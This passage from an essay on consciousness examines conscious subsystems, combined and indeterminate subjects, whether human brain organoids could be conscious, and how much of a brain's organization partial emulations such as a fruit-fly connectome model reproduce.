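Finally, Fischer and colleagues think the probabilities should be low and are easy to overturn. Nobody has evidence that could settle the question, and someone could just as well invent a theory on which small brains matter more because they have fewer resources for dampening intense feelings. Fischer and colleagues suggest treating different kinds of brain roughly alike until better evidence appears, or at least limiting how much money is given to causes based on the possibility of conscious subsystems.

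Fischer and colleagues also mention a suggestion by Carl Shulman that doesn't involve hidden subjects. Each detection of an edge or a colour might add a little visual experience to a single person's total, much as each pixel adds to an image. They reply that, if only good and bad feelings matter, the number of detections would matter only if they felt good or bad, and they expect relatively few of a brain's components to add such feelings.

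Hidden subjects could matter morally even if amounts of experience don't add up. *What if We Contain Multiple Morally Relevant Subjects?* (Crummett 2022) defines a non-agential subject as one that exists within an organism and has morally significant experiences, but isn't responsible for some or all of the organism's voluntary actions. Crummett thinks it is a live possibility that typical adults contain such subjects, and that this would affect a variety of ethical issues. For example, if a prisoner's brain contained a non-agential subject, that subject might suffer for a crime it had no part in choosing. One such subject would be enough to raise this problem, whatever the total quantity of suffering.

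### Combining minds

A whole might also be conscious because its conscious parts join together. In *Combining Minds* (2019), the philosopher Luke Roelofs argues that people are too used to thinking of a mind as an indivisible unity. Roelofs gives the central definition in a blog post about the book, *Why Think About Composite Subjectivity?* One subject's experiences are a mere combination of other subjects' experiences if those other experiences, and the relations among them, fully ground and explain the first subject's.

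If a person's experience were a combination of this kind, adding it to the experiences of the parts would count it twice, like adding the weight of a wall to the weight of its bricks. The left hemisphere, the right hemisphere and the whole brain could all be conscious without there being three people's worth of experience in one head. Roelofs's view could therefore make it easier to accept that the parts are conscious.

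A whole can have conscious parts without being conscious itself. Roelofs notes in another post, *Composite Subjectivity and Functional Structure*, that the solar system contains conscious brains but isn't conscious in any ordinary sense. Roelofs also suggests that some relation between the hemispheres unifies their experiences while leaving each hemisphere conscious of some of them. Roelofs has no developed theory of this relation and calls the name "phenomenal binding" a label for ignorance. Without such a theory, it is hard to tell which collections of conscious parts make up a further mind.

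Many philosophers would object that no experience can belong to two subjects, since experiences are private. In a thesis also called *Combining Minds*, Roelofs argues that a weaker rule is enough to protect privacy and allows a whole to share the experiences of its parts. But Roelofs thinks the experiences of different subjects can probably be unified only if the subjects share parts or one is part of the other. If so, the experiences of two separate copies of a brain could not be unified, and combination gives no reason to doubt Duplication.

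### When there is no whole number

All of these sums assume a definite number of subjects. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, reject that assumption. They define a subject as a bundle of experiences that are all unified with one another. Most theories explain consciousness by processes that can overlap or be partly complete, such as broadcasting information to other systems, so Schwitzgebel and Nelson see no reason why experiences should always fall into discrete bundles.

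Schwitzgebel and Nelson use a case from Roelofs in which someone joins two conscious brains, one neural connection at a time, until they form a single subject. If there are two subjects at the beginning and one at the end, the number must change either suddenly or gradually. They find it implausible that one tiny connection could turn two subjects into one. Roelofs avoids the choice by accepting a radical form of panpsychism, on which every collection of things is a distinct subject, so the number never changes.

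Schwitzgebel and Nelson distinguish an indeterminate number of subjects, where there is no fact about whether there are, say, one or two, from an intermediate number, such as exactly 0.36. They don't choose between these, and accept that it isn't obvious what could determine a particular fraction. For larger numbers, they doubt that a single figure would be enough. They imagine an artificial system in orbit that controls 200 robots on a planet. There might be one subject if the system and robots were closely connected, and 201 if the connections were sparse. Counting a case in between as 101 subjects would make it sound too much like 101 ordinary people.

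Schwitzgebel and Nelson accept that ordinary vertebrates may nearly always contain a whole number of subjects, so their argument doesn't show that the number of subjects in a human head is indefinite. Gottlieb and Fischer assume that there is always an objective answer to how many subjects an animal contains. But if Schwitzgebel and Nelson are right about other systems, additivity can fail because there are no definite amounts to add.

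The most common objection to partly unified experiences is that nobody can imagine them. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that the demand to imagine them contradicts itself, because imagining two such experiences in a single act makes them fully unified. A creature with a partly divided mind might remember or imagine them in a partly divided way.

Their clearest example involves two aliens whose brains share a little tissue. Each has a million experiences of its own, and they share one, the faint sound of a distant motor. They are plausibly two subjects with one experience in common. If the brains slowly fuse until the aliens share a million experiences and differ only in a coloured dot at the edge of vision, they are plausibly one subject who is very slightly disunified. Somewhere in between, there is no definite answer to how many subjects there are.

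Suppose the shared experience is a severe pain instead of a sound. If we count experiences, there is one pain throughout, but when the aliens share almost nothing else, this seems to overlook that two individuals are suffering. If we count subjects, the pain matters twice at the beginning and once at the end, and nobody can work out a total for the cases in between.

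## What do brain organoids copy, and could one be conscious?

Brain organoids are physically more like a brain than any other partial duplicate scientists now build, because they consist of living human neurons that signal to one another. But if organizational invariance is true, the neurons matter for consciousness only because of the organization they produce, so what matters is how closely the interactions among an organoid's cells match those in a conscious brain.

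### How researchers grow them

Researchers grow brain organoids from pluripotent stem cells, which can become almost any kind of cell in the body. These stem cells come from embryos or from an adult's skin or blood cells that have been reprogrammed. In a suitable liquid, they form a ball and begin to develop into neural tissue. Progenitor cells gather around small cavities and divide, and the neurons they produce form layers around the progenitors, roughly as they do in a fetus. The researchers don't choose where each neuron goes or what it connects to.

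Croxford and Bayne (2024), in *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness*, distinguish three types:

- **Regionalised organoids** resemble one part of the brain, such as the forebrain or the hippocampus. Researchers add signalling chemicals that steer the cells toward that region. These organoids are fairly consistent, but much simpler than the region they model.
- **Unguided organoids** develop without such signals and contain several regions. They vary more. Cell types appear in random places and proportions, the same region can form twice, and others may be missing.
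- **Assembloids** are combinations of separately grown organoids, or of organoids and other kinds of cell.

The review *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness* describes an early assembloid that joined organoids of the upper (dorsal) and lower (ventral) forebrain. In it, inhibitory neurons, which dampen the activity of other cells, migrated in jumps as they do in a fetus, then formed working connections with excitatory neurons.

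### Size, cells and maturity

Wood, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, estimate that a typical organoid has tens of millions of neurons and that the largest are about the size of a little fingernail. The most advanced have more neurons than a cockroach but fewer than an adult mouse, and at most about a thousandth as many as a human brain.

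Organoids stay small partly because they have no blood vessels, which often leaves the centre without cells. In *Why brain organoids are not conscious yet*, Kosik (2024) notes that they also lack microglia, the brain's immune cells, which come from a different tissue in the embryo. They don't reproduce the process that enlarged the upper layers of the human cortex, where much of its local circuitry lies, and they vary even under the most controlled conditions. Some laboratories have added microglia or simple vessels, and Wood and colleagues expect such advances to make organoids considerably larger and more complex.

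The mixture of cells changes as an organoid ages. In *Complex oscillatory waves emerging from cortical organoids model early human brain network development* (2019), Trujillo, Gao and colleagues analysed gene activity in 15,990 cells from regionalised cortical organoids between one and ten months old. At one month, more than 70 per cent of the cells were progenitors. At three and six months, most were excitatory neurons or glia, and glia eventually made up about 40 per cent. Inhibitory neurons appeared mainly from six months and reached about 15 per cent of the neurons by ten months.

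The range of cell types is reproducible across organoids. The review *Bioengineered human brain organoids and organ-on-chip platforms* cites an analysis of 166,242 cells from 21 forebrain organoids, in which 95 per cent of the organoids produced very similar sets of cortical cell types. But two organoids can contain the same cell types in the same proportions and still have different connections between the cells.

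Researchers estimate an organoid's maturity mostly by comparing its gene activity with that of fetal tissue. According to *Old enough to be a model?*, most methods yield cells like those of the fetal cortex in the second trimester. Wood and colleagues put the present limit at about 24 weeks after conception, but according to the organ-on-chip review, long culture can reproduce some features of the brain just after birth. Kosik doubts that a single age means much, because separate genes control the timing of different developmental processes and a small piece of tissue can be ahead in one respect and behind in another.

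An organoid that matches second-trimester brain tissue matches tissue that has barely become active. *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain with Microelectrode Arrays* cites recordings from slices of human fetal cortex. The researchers detected no nerve impulses at 23 weeks of pregnancy, but at 26 weeks neurons in the deeper layers could fire.

### The comparison with premature babies

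Trujillo and colleagues also recorded the organoids' electrical activity every week for ten months. They placed organoids in eight wells, each with 64 electrodes 0.2 millimetres apart. The electrodes picked up the firing of nearby cells and the local field potential, which is mainly the sum of slower currents at many synapses.

At about two months, the organoids were mostly quiet, with a brief burst of synchronized firing roughly every 20 seconds. From four months, firing peaked again 300 to 500 milliseconds after each burst began, and by six months the bursts contained a regular rhythm of two to three cycles per second. Simpler balls of neurons didn't develop this rhythm.

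The bursts also became less regular. The team measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between bursts divided by their mean. Intervals of 20, 20 and 20 seconds give a value of 0, while intervals of 5, 10 and 45 seconds, which have the same mean, give about 0.9. The organoids' coefficient rose from nearly 0 at two months to about 1 at ten months, the value that random timing would produce.

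The synchronized bursts depended on signals between neurons. Drugs that blocked the receptors for glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, stopped the bursts. Blocking a receptor for the inhibitory transmitter GABA made bursts more frequent but removed the rhythm inside them.

Like organoids, premature babies have bursts of brain activity separated by quiet periods, a pattern that doctors call *tracé discontinu*. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two using features measurable in both kinds of recording. According to *Theoretical Neurobiology of Consciousness Applied to Human Cerebral Organoids* (Owen, Huang and colleagues, 2023), the team used EEG from babies of 24 to 38 weeks to build a machine-learning model that could predict an organoid's age in culture from its electrical activity. Trujillo and colleagues concluded that the network dynamics of organoids more than 28 weeks old resemble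 those of premature babies.

The resemblance covers only some features of the EEG, and its closeness varied between them. These features describe the timing and strength of activity, which very different networks can share. Whitehead, Laudiano-Dray and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous activation of cortical somatosensory networks depresses their excitability in preterm human neonates*, note that the mechanism of the babies' bursts is unclear. They tested whether mutually exciting neurons become temporarily less responsive after firing together, and found that activation does leave these networks less excitable. If something that simple produces the pattern, it could appear in many networks with quite different wiring. Small slabs of animal cortex isolated from the rest of the brain were also active only every 10 to 30 seconds.

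The resemblance does not show that organoids are conscious. Croxford and Bayne see no reason to think that *tracé discontinu* has a direct role in consciousness, since it may only prepare the brain for later development. They add that these were highly simplified organoids of a single region, and that the same finding in a more complex organoid might be stronger evidence. Owen and colleagues likewise deny that similar activity implies similar subjective states. It is also uncertain when a fetus or a premature baby becomes conscious, so even a perfect match with their brain activity would not settle whether organoids are.

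### Firing patterns, senses and feedback

Later recordings showed more structure inside the bursts. Kosik describes organoids in which one group of neurons forms a rigid "backbone" that marks each burst, while a more variable group may be free to form new associations with it. Sensory experience could not have created this arrangement. Kosik interprets it as a framework ready to encode experience, and asks whether such a framework could be conscious without any content.

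Researchers have also given organoids limited connections to the outside. Kreitmair (2023), in *Consciousness and the Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Research*, cites some that contain light-sensitive cells linked to other neurons, and some that make muscle contract through a piece of mouse spinal cord. Croxford and Bayne mention assembloids that include retinal or spinal organoids.

Organoids are most fully connected when implanted in a living animal. Researchers implanted human cortical organoids in the touch-processing area of newborn rats' brains. Kosik reports that the organoids received signals from the rats' thalamus and cortex, that the human neurons responded to sensory stimulation, and that activating those neurons with light could make the rats seek a reward. The implant then has live boundary signals and influences behaviour, but the signals and the behaviour are the rat's. If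 the implant contributes to any experience, the most obvious candidate is the rat's.

Claims about learning are weaker. Brett Kagan and colleagues connected a flat culture of neurons, not an organoid, to a simulated game of Pong. Electrodes stimulated the culture according to how it was playing, and the team claimed that its activity became "intelligent and sentient". Kosik finds the statistical support weak, and he finds it hard to understand how neurons could interpret such stimulation. He would conclude only that patterns of stimulation can alter the connections between neurons.

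In another experiment, an organoid processed recordings of Japanese vowels. It received no feedback about its success and served as a "reservoir", a network that turns simple inputs into complicated patterns of activity that a computer can classify. Stimulation changed the organoid's connections, but Kosik thinks the evidence that this was learning is weak here too. Even clear learning wouldn't show that the organoid was conscious, because Kosik says learning can occur without consciousness.

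### How much of a brain's organization do they match?

Some of the six ways in which a copy can be partial hardly affect organoids. Trujillo's organoids lived for ten months, long enough to go through long sequences of states. Their living synapses have state variables that engineers often leave out of models. They also have counterfactual transitions of their own. They responded when the researchers added drugs, whereas a recording would have continued unchanged.

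Missing components are a more serious problem. Organoids lack whole brain regions, some cell types and the boundary signals. *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications* reports that network activity in organoids is immature and simplified, and that they lack long-range inputs. Unlike an isolated hemisphere, which has lost such inputs, an ordinary organoid never had them, so they couldn't shape its wiring.

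The main difficulty is copying the connections between neurons. An organoid grown from a woman's skin cells has her genes, but genes only make some connections more likely than others. Which neurons connect also depends on chance and activity. Organoids grown from similar cells differ from one another, so they can't all be copies of the same region of her brain, and there is no reason to expect any of them to be.

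A rough calculation shows how unlikely an organoid is to match a patch of brain by accident. A patch of only 1,000 neurons has 999,000 possible one-way connections. If a tenth of them exist, there are about 10¹⁴¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to choose which ones. A functional isomorph needn't have its neurons in the same places, so any neuron in the organoid can correspond to any neuron in the patch. That still leaves at least 10¹³⁸⁰⁰⁰ different patterns. Development makes some patterns far more likely than others, but it would have to exclude nearly all of them to make a match probable. The calculation also leaves out the strengths of the connections.

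An organoid would be more likely to match a brain region if a coarser description would do, such as the average activity of each type of cell in each layer. Chalmers allows that a level above single neurons might be enough. But a description of part of a brain would have to determine how that part's output responds to every possible input. An organoid with distorted layers and immature cells is unlikely to match an adult region in that respect.

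Every brain and every organoid probably contains pairs of neurons that excite each other, and some of these pairs may be close enough to count as functional isomorphs. But if such a pair were conscious, organizational invariance implies that a pair of suitable silicon chips would be too. The principle can therefore link an organoid to an adult brain only through such small fragments, which hardly anyone would expect to have experiences.

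The fetal brain is a better comparison, but an organoid doesn't copy the wiring of any particular fetus either. If the cortex isn't conscious before signals from the thalamus reach it, an exact copy of the cortex at that stage wouldn't be conscious.

None of this shows that organoids are unconscious, because the principle gives only a sufficient condition, and a system with a new kind of organization could have experiences of its own. But if the principle is true, an argument that organoids are conscious must be based on something in their organization, not just on the fact that their cells are human.

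### Embodiment and representation

Croxford and Bayne argue that organoids without senses or a body are not plausible candidates for consciousness. They look for constraints that many theories of consciousness ought to accept, rather than starting from one theory, because a recent review counted 22 neurobiological theories and none has general support. They also don't rely on tests, because many of the tests that doctors use on unresponsive patients require the patient to follow an instruction or process a sound, which these organoids can't do.

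One argument is that only a brain with a history of interacting with the world through a body has a real chance of supporting consciousness. Croxford and Bayne compare this with reading. Someone who had never seen text might conceivably be able to read, but in fact only people with long experience of written words can. Likewise, the only systems we know to be conscious have had bodies. A brain can dream without using its senses, but every brain we know to dream has had a body and past interaction with the world.

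They support this with evidence about development. Genes lay down initial connections, and activity from the body and senses then strengthens some and removes others. People born with cataracts in both eyes have lasting trouble seeing fine detail and shape if surgeons remove the cataracts after the age of ten, but people who develop cataracts as adults recover normal vision immediately after surgery, even if it happens decades later.

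The cataract evidence supports a weaker conclusion than the one Croxford and Bayne draw. Patients who had surgery late do see, though poorly. Early input evidently affects what people can experience, but it doesn't follow that a brain with no input would experience nothing. Every known conscious system has a bodily history, but this is also limited evidence that consciousness requires one, since until recently there were no brain-like systems without such a history.

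The embodiment constraint leaves open whether a bodily history matters in itself, which would conflict with organizational invariance, or only because of the wiring it produces. Most of their argument requires only that the wiring matters, since they say the necessary neural organization is extremely unlikely to arise without a body. They come closer to requiring the history itself when they suggest that tissue resembling the visual cortex may not be a visual cortex unless it developed in an embodied brain.

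Their other constraint is that only systems with representations can be conscious. A representation is a state that stands for something, as a word or map does. Many rival theories imply this constraint. Some say an experience is a representation that guides thought and action, and others say a mental state becomes conscious when the brain represents it.

Croxford and Bayne argue that nothing is a representation unless some system uses it as one. Seaweed on a beach might happen to form the letters "dragon", but they aren't a word unless somebody reads them as one. A pattern of firing in an organoid may resemble a pattern that stands for a touch on the hand in a person, but Croxford and Bayne argue that nothing in the organoid uses it that way.

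Croxford and Bayne argue that the pattern does not get its meaning from the organoid's resemblance to a human brain. A 3D-printed model of the brain's map of the body would also have the right shape, but it represents nothing unless someone uses it. This argument is convincing against resemblance alone but less decisive against an organoid whose regions respond to one another, because one region might use another's signals in some minimal sense. Anyone who claims that these signals have meaning would still have to explain what they are for in a system with no body to control and nothing outside it to represent correctly or incorrectly.

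Croxford and Bayne limit their conclusion to organoids that are cut off from the world. They accept that there may be a strong case for precaution with organoids implanted in animals or connected to robots.

### Objections to confident denial

Wood and colleagues dispute the claim that consciousness in organoids is biologically unfounded or decades away, and they call confident scepticism increasingly untenable. Their argument covers unguided organoids and assembloids. They accept that an organoid of a single brain region may lack the architecture that consciousness needs.

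Wood and colleagues argue that scientists value organoids because they develop as human brains do, and human brains become conscious as they develop. Heart organoids begin to beat once they are mature enough, so sceptics should have to explain why brain organoids would acquire the brain's other functions but not consciousness. Wood and colleagues also point out that people once doubted that the human central nervous system could develop outside an embryo, and organoids proved them wrong.

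The dispute depends largely on whether consciousness can develop without experience. A heart can beat outside the body because its own cells generate the rhythm. If consciousness likewise arises from activity that neural tissue produces by itself, Wood and colleagues are right to expect it in a mature enough organoid. But growth alone won't be enough if consciousness needs circuits that only experience can shape. The firing backbone that Kosik describes shows that some organized activity develops without experience, but not that this activity is the kind that produces consciousness.

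Wood and colleagues also say that organoids have reached the equivalent of about 24 weeks of fetal development, and that connections between the thalamus and the cortex, which some scientists think make conscious pain possible, form between 24 and 28 weeks. A cortical organoid has no thalamus, so it won't form those connections at any age, but an assembloid that includes thalamic tissue might.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wood and colleagues object to ruling consciousness out, but concede that an organoid with the right networks might be an "empty house" with no experience in it. Croxford and Bayne don't claim to rule it out. They disagree about the burden of proof, which Wood and colleagues put on the sceptic. Croxford and Bayne want grounds for reasonable suspicion before anyone takes precautions, because theories that allow that organoids could be conscious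 often allow the same for thermostats.

### Three theories applied to organoids

Owen and colleagues ask what an organoid would need to be conscious under particular theories, without endorsing any of them. According to the temporal circuit hypothesis, consciousness depends on the brain switching between a network directed at the self and one directed at the surroundings. An organoid would therefore need sensory information about its surroundings, which an isolated organoid lacks, and a self that is aware of them. Of the three theories, this one is the least favourable to organoids.

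On global workspace theory, an organoid would need a network that receives information from several specialized systems and makes it available to all of them in order to be conscious. These parts wouldn't have to look like those of an adult brain, but they would be hard to recognize. Scientists identify a speech area, for example, because it is active when people speak. An organoid has no such abilities, so they can't identify its specialized systems this way. It is also unclear what information an organoid would have available to broadcast.

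Integrated information theory is the theory most favourable to organoid consciousness. It requires only that a system's parts affect one another strongly enough as a whole, so an organoid could qualify without senses, behaviour or a self. Owen and colleagues stress that the structure of the connections matters more than the number of neurons. A large organoid in which signals travel mostly one way could have less integrated information than a small one with many loops. The theory also allows for degrees of consciousness, so a conscious organoid could be much less conscious than a person.

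Under integrated information theory, even a kidney organoid could be conscious if its cells had the right causal structure. Owen and colleagues suggest that an organoid implanted in an animal might become part of the physical basis of the animal's consciousness, and ask whether it could instead have an experience of its own. Oddly, under the theory's exclusion postulate, the answer could change as the connections between the implant and the animal grew.

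Researchers might test organoids for integration with a version of the perturbational complexity index. But the objection that Cecconi and colleagues raised fully applies here, because they would have no independent way to tell what score a conscious organoid would have.

### What a conscious organoid would be owed

If a test for consciousness worked, some people would like to use it to measure an organoid's degree of consciousness, infer its moral status (how much it matters for its own sake) and set research protections to match. Kreitmair illustrates the idea with scores on the perturbational complexity index. Patients in a vegetative state scored below 0.31, those in or emerging from a minimally conscious state scored 0.32 to 0.49, and conscious patients with locked-in syndrome scored 0.51 to 0.62.

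She rejects the inference because, like Bayne, Hohwy and Adrian Owen, she doesn't think consciousness comes in degrees. In her view, an organoid either has experiences or it doesn't, and a being's moral status depends on what experiences it can have. She imagines one being that can experience only light or dark and another that can have a thousand different experiences. Neither ever behaves in any way, and both are equally conscious, but she thinks the second's death would be a greater loss.

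This makes the range of possible experiences important, which seems right for losses like death but less obviously right for harm. An organoid that could feel only pain would have a very narrow range, yet many people would worry about it more than about one that could see a thousand colours but could not suffer. Kreitmair accepts that possible states can't simply be added up. But she suggests that for a being with no sense of time passing, pain may lose what makes it bad, and she thinks it far from obvious that such a pain would matter more than an experience of blue.

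Whichever view is right, a single score can't show what an organoid is able to experience. Kreitmair doubts that any brain measure will provide enough detail. She concludes that researchers need another basis for deciding on protections, probably a judgment about how much risk of being wrong they should accept.

### A larger organoid

These positions give different predictions for an organoid much larger than today's. The table separates growth from adding senses and a way to act, because on some views only one of these matters.

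| View | Larger, but still isolated | Larger, with senses and a way to act |
|---|---|---|
| Croxford and Bayne | Still very unlikely to be conscious | A real possibility that may justify precaution |
| Kosik | An open question, but not plausible with near-future technology | A possibility to take more seriously, especially with feedback and more brain-like circuits |
| Wood and colleagues | Reasonable to expect consciousness eventually, if several regions mature and connect | Not a requirement |
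| Temporal circuit hypothesis | Not conscious without a representation of its surroundings | Conscious if it also has a self and switches between the two networks |
| Global workspace theory | Conscious only if it broadcasts information among specialized systems | The same condition, with more information to broadcast |
| Integrated information theory | Depends on how its parts affect one another, not on size | The same condition |
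| Kreitmair | Conscious or not, with no degrees between, and its range of experiences probably unknowable | The same, since its behaviour would be too unfamiliar to interpret |

Size alone is not decisive on any of these views. On most of them, having ten times as many neurons in the same loose arrangement would make little difference, and under integrated information theory the result might be several small conscious systems. Connecting a few regions, or attaching a camera and a motor, could matter more than years of growth. The slow waves in isolated hemispheres also give reason to doubt that growth alone would be enough.

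The bodies that advise on this research have so far agreed with the sceptics. According to Wood and colleagues, the International Society for Stem Cell Research exempts brain organoids from some of its stricter review procedures because it finds no biological evidence that they are conscious or feel pain. The German National Academy of Sciences, the Leopoldina, doesn't expect consciousness to emerge in organoids in the foreseeable future, and so concluded in 2022 that the research raises no immediate ethical or legal concerns. Both judgements cover only current and near-future organoids, and would need review if researchers built large assembloids or gave organoids working senses. The lack of evidence is also limited support, because no accepted test could detect consciousness in an organoid. Wood and colleagues therefore want continuing assessment as the technology advances, while Croxford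 and Bayne see no case for precaution until an organoid has some connection to a body or the world.

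## How much of a brain do partial emulations copy?

Brain organoids consist of living neurons, but nobody decides how those neurons connect. In a brain emulation, which is a computer model of a nervous system, an engineer can copy the connections of one particular animal's brain. The engineer must also choose how much of each cell to represent, and current models represent very little. The implications of organizational invariance for a model therefore depend on whether the model omits any of the brain's organization.

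### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. To make one, researchers preserve a brain after death, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, image these with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from section to section. Complete maps exist only for small animals, such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, explain why a map isn't enough to run a brain. An emulation may also need:

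- **Cell dynamics.** Neurons with different ion channels respond differently to the same input.
- **Synaptic strengths and signs.** A synapse may excite or inhibit, strongly or weakly, depending on its transmitter and receptors. Electron microscope images show little of either.
- **Modulators.** Dopamine, neuropeptides and similar chemicals change how neurons respond. The fly has about 50 genes for neuropeptide precursors alone, and researchers can track only a few such chemicals in a living brain.
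- **Plasticity.** Synapses strengthen, weaken, grow and disappear with use.
- **Glia.** Nobody knows how much these cells contribute to a brain's dynamics.
- **A body.** Muscles, senses and hormones supply many of the signals that a brain works on.

Researchers can't yet infer most of this from the wiring. Recording the living brain first would help, but nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. The best recordings cover about 80 per cent of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of a roundworm's neurons.

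### Levels of emulation

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) distinguish a simulation, which mimics a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also reproduces their internal causes. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably invent one.

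Sandberg and Bostrom make the distinction precise by describing a system with two rules:

x(t + 1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A system has a state x, an input I, an output O and a rule f for changing its state. A model simulates the system if it produces nearly the same outputs from the same inputs. It emulates the system if its states can be matched one to one with the system's so that they also change according to f.

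A match between whole states is slightly looser than what Chalmers requires, because it could hold even if no part of the model corresponded to any particular neuron. Chalmers excludes this by requiring a distinct region for every component.

Sandberg and Bostrom accept that an emulation would drift from its original, because brains are noisy and perhaps chaotic. They ask only that it behave as the original might have with the same noise. This is compatible with organizational invariance, because a drifted emulation would have the experiences the original would have had in the same state.

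How much detail the state x must contain is a separate question. Sandberg and Bostrom adapt a scale of 11 levels, which the neuroscientist John Fiala introduced at a workshop in Oxford in 2007:

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Information processing, as in classical AI programs |
| 2 | Brain regions and the links between them |
| 3 | The average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
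| 4 | The firing of neurons and the changing states of synapses |
| 5 | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents, voltages and modulation |
| 6 | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins and levels of gene expression |
| 8 | The states of protein complexes |
| 9 | The locations of those complexes and the cell's internal geometry |
| 10 | The positions of single molecules |
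| 11 | Quantum interactions |

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* uses "partial brain emulation" for a model of a subsystem or a small volume of brain. A model can also be partial in how much detail it includes. On the paper's scale, a level 4 model of every neuron in a brain still has no variable for the concentration of any ion, transmitter or protein.

Whether a level 4 model is a partial duplicate in the sense relevant to organizational invariance depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Two scales are separate if the larger one behaves the same way regardless of the details of the smaller one. A computer's logic operations are separate from the exact currents in its circuits, so an emulator can ignore the currents. In a turbulent fluid, nobody can predict the large movements without modelling the small ones. If a brain's scales separate at level 4, a level 4 model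 could satisfy Chalmers's grain clause, which requires enough detail to determine behavioural dispositions. If they don't, the variables the model omits are part of the organization.

Nobody knows where the separation occurs, or whether there is one. The workshop consensus was that whole brain emulation would need a model somewhere between levels 4 and 6. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought that levels 8 or 9 might be necessary at first. Fiala thought that capturing what is specific to an individual brain would take at least level 4, and that capturing everything its ion channels and internal chemistry contribute would probably take level 6 or deeper.

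### A model of the fruit fly's brain

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a model from the connectome of an adult fruit fly. It contains 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Each neuron has a voltage v and an incoming signal g, which obey

dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀))/T and dg/dt = −g/τ

The resting voltage V₀ is −52 millivolts, T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. The incoming signal, g, sets the level that the voltage moves toward, and soon dies away. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to rest and can't respond again for 2.2 milliseconds. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, g in each neuron it connects to rises by 0.275 millivolts per synapse if the firing neuron is excitatory, or falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory.

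These equations imply that one spike raises a resting neuron's voltage by at most about 16 per cent of the amount added to g. A single spike can therefore make a resting neuron fire only if at least 162 synapses connect the sending neuron to it. With fewer synapses, several spikes have to arrive close together to make it fire.

The pattern of connections and the number of synapses in each come from one fly's brain. A machine-learning system inferred the transmitters from the appearance of the synapses in the images. Shiu and colleagues took the electrical constants from earlier fly studies and gave every neuron the same ones. They assumed that each neuron either excites or inhibits all its targets, that glutamate always inhibits, and that dopamine, serotonin and octopamine always excite. They also assumed that no neuron fires without stimulation. They adjusted only one number, the 0.275 millivolts,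 so that firing the fly's sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second would drive MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, at about 80 per cent of its maximum.

Zanichelli and colleagues rate models on seven scales that run from pure simulation to full emulation. The fly model is near the top of some and at the bottom of others:

| Feature | Range of the scale | Fly brain model |
|---|---|---|
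| Connections | Artificial to fully verified | Measured in one fly |
| Neurons included | A small circuit to the whole body | Nearly all of the brain |
| Cell types | One type to many, possibly with glia | Excitatory and inhibitory |
| Plasticity | None to growth and pruning | None |
| Detail of each neuron | Simple units to many compartments | A single point that fires |
| Neuromodulation | None to several interacting systems | None |
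| Time resolution | No time to microseconds | The scale of single spikes |

#### How well it predicts

Shiu and colleagues used the model to predict which neurons take part in feeding and in grooming the antennae, then compared its predictions with living flies. Of the 164 predictions they could check, 91 per cent were right.

In the largest test, researchers activated 106 types of neuron one at a time with light and watched whether the fly extended its proboscis. The model predicted that 11 types would drive MN9, and 10 of those caused extension. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of those did cause extension. Because only 14 types had any effect, predicting "no effect" every time would have been right in 87 per cent of cases, which makes the model's results less impressive than they look. Excluding this test, 84 per cent of the model's predictions were correct.

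Some of the model's successes were surprising, though. Taste neurons called Ir94e seemed to attract flies to weak salt, but the model predicted that they would suppress feeding. When the researchers activated them, flies extended the proboscis less often to weak sugar but still responded to strong sugar, as the model had predicted. In the grooming circuit, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same cell, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate the cell strongly, and recordings from living flies confirmed this. The model's behavior also depended on the correct wiring. Stimulating the sugar neurons always activated MN9 with the correct connections, but in only 1 of 100 simulations when Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths at random.

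The model's errors are just as informative. Activating a type of neuron called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but not the model. Phantom seems to inhibit a neuron that inhibits part of the feeding circuit, so in a living fly, activating Phantom would lift that inhibition. In the model the second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing. Another type, Usnea, is necessary for normal feeding but not important in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, which the model omits. When they blocked a gene that the cells need to process neuropeptides, feeding fell just as it did when they silenced the cells.

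The assumed signs matter too. If glutamate excited neurons instead of inhibiting them, bitter tastes would no longer suppress feeding in the model.

#### What invariance implies for it

Chalmers thought the level of neurons was probably fine enough for the principle to apply to a brain. The fly model has a component for almost every neuron, but this doesn't establish that it qualifies, because choosing neurons as the components leaves open how many state variables each one needs. The model gives each neuron little more than a voltage and an incoming signal.

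Phantom and Usnea are evidence that this is too few, since the missing activity and chemistry appear to change what a fly does. Hunger, sleep, mating and learning also change how flies respond to the same stimulus, and the model has no way to store these effects. It is therefore too coarse-grained to determine a fly's behavioural dispositions. The principle gives no reason to think that the model has a fly's experiences, if flies have any, even though it includes nearly all the neurons.

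The model's states also differ from those of a living fly's brain, which is always active. The simulated brain is silent until the researchers stimulate some of its neurons, and each run lasts one second. When the sugar neurons fire at 200 spikes a second, 455 of the 127,400 neurons respond. Under these conditions, the model would not match a behaving fly even with a perfect set of variables.

### Flies with simulated bodies

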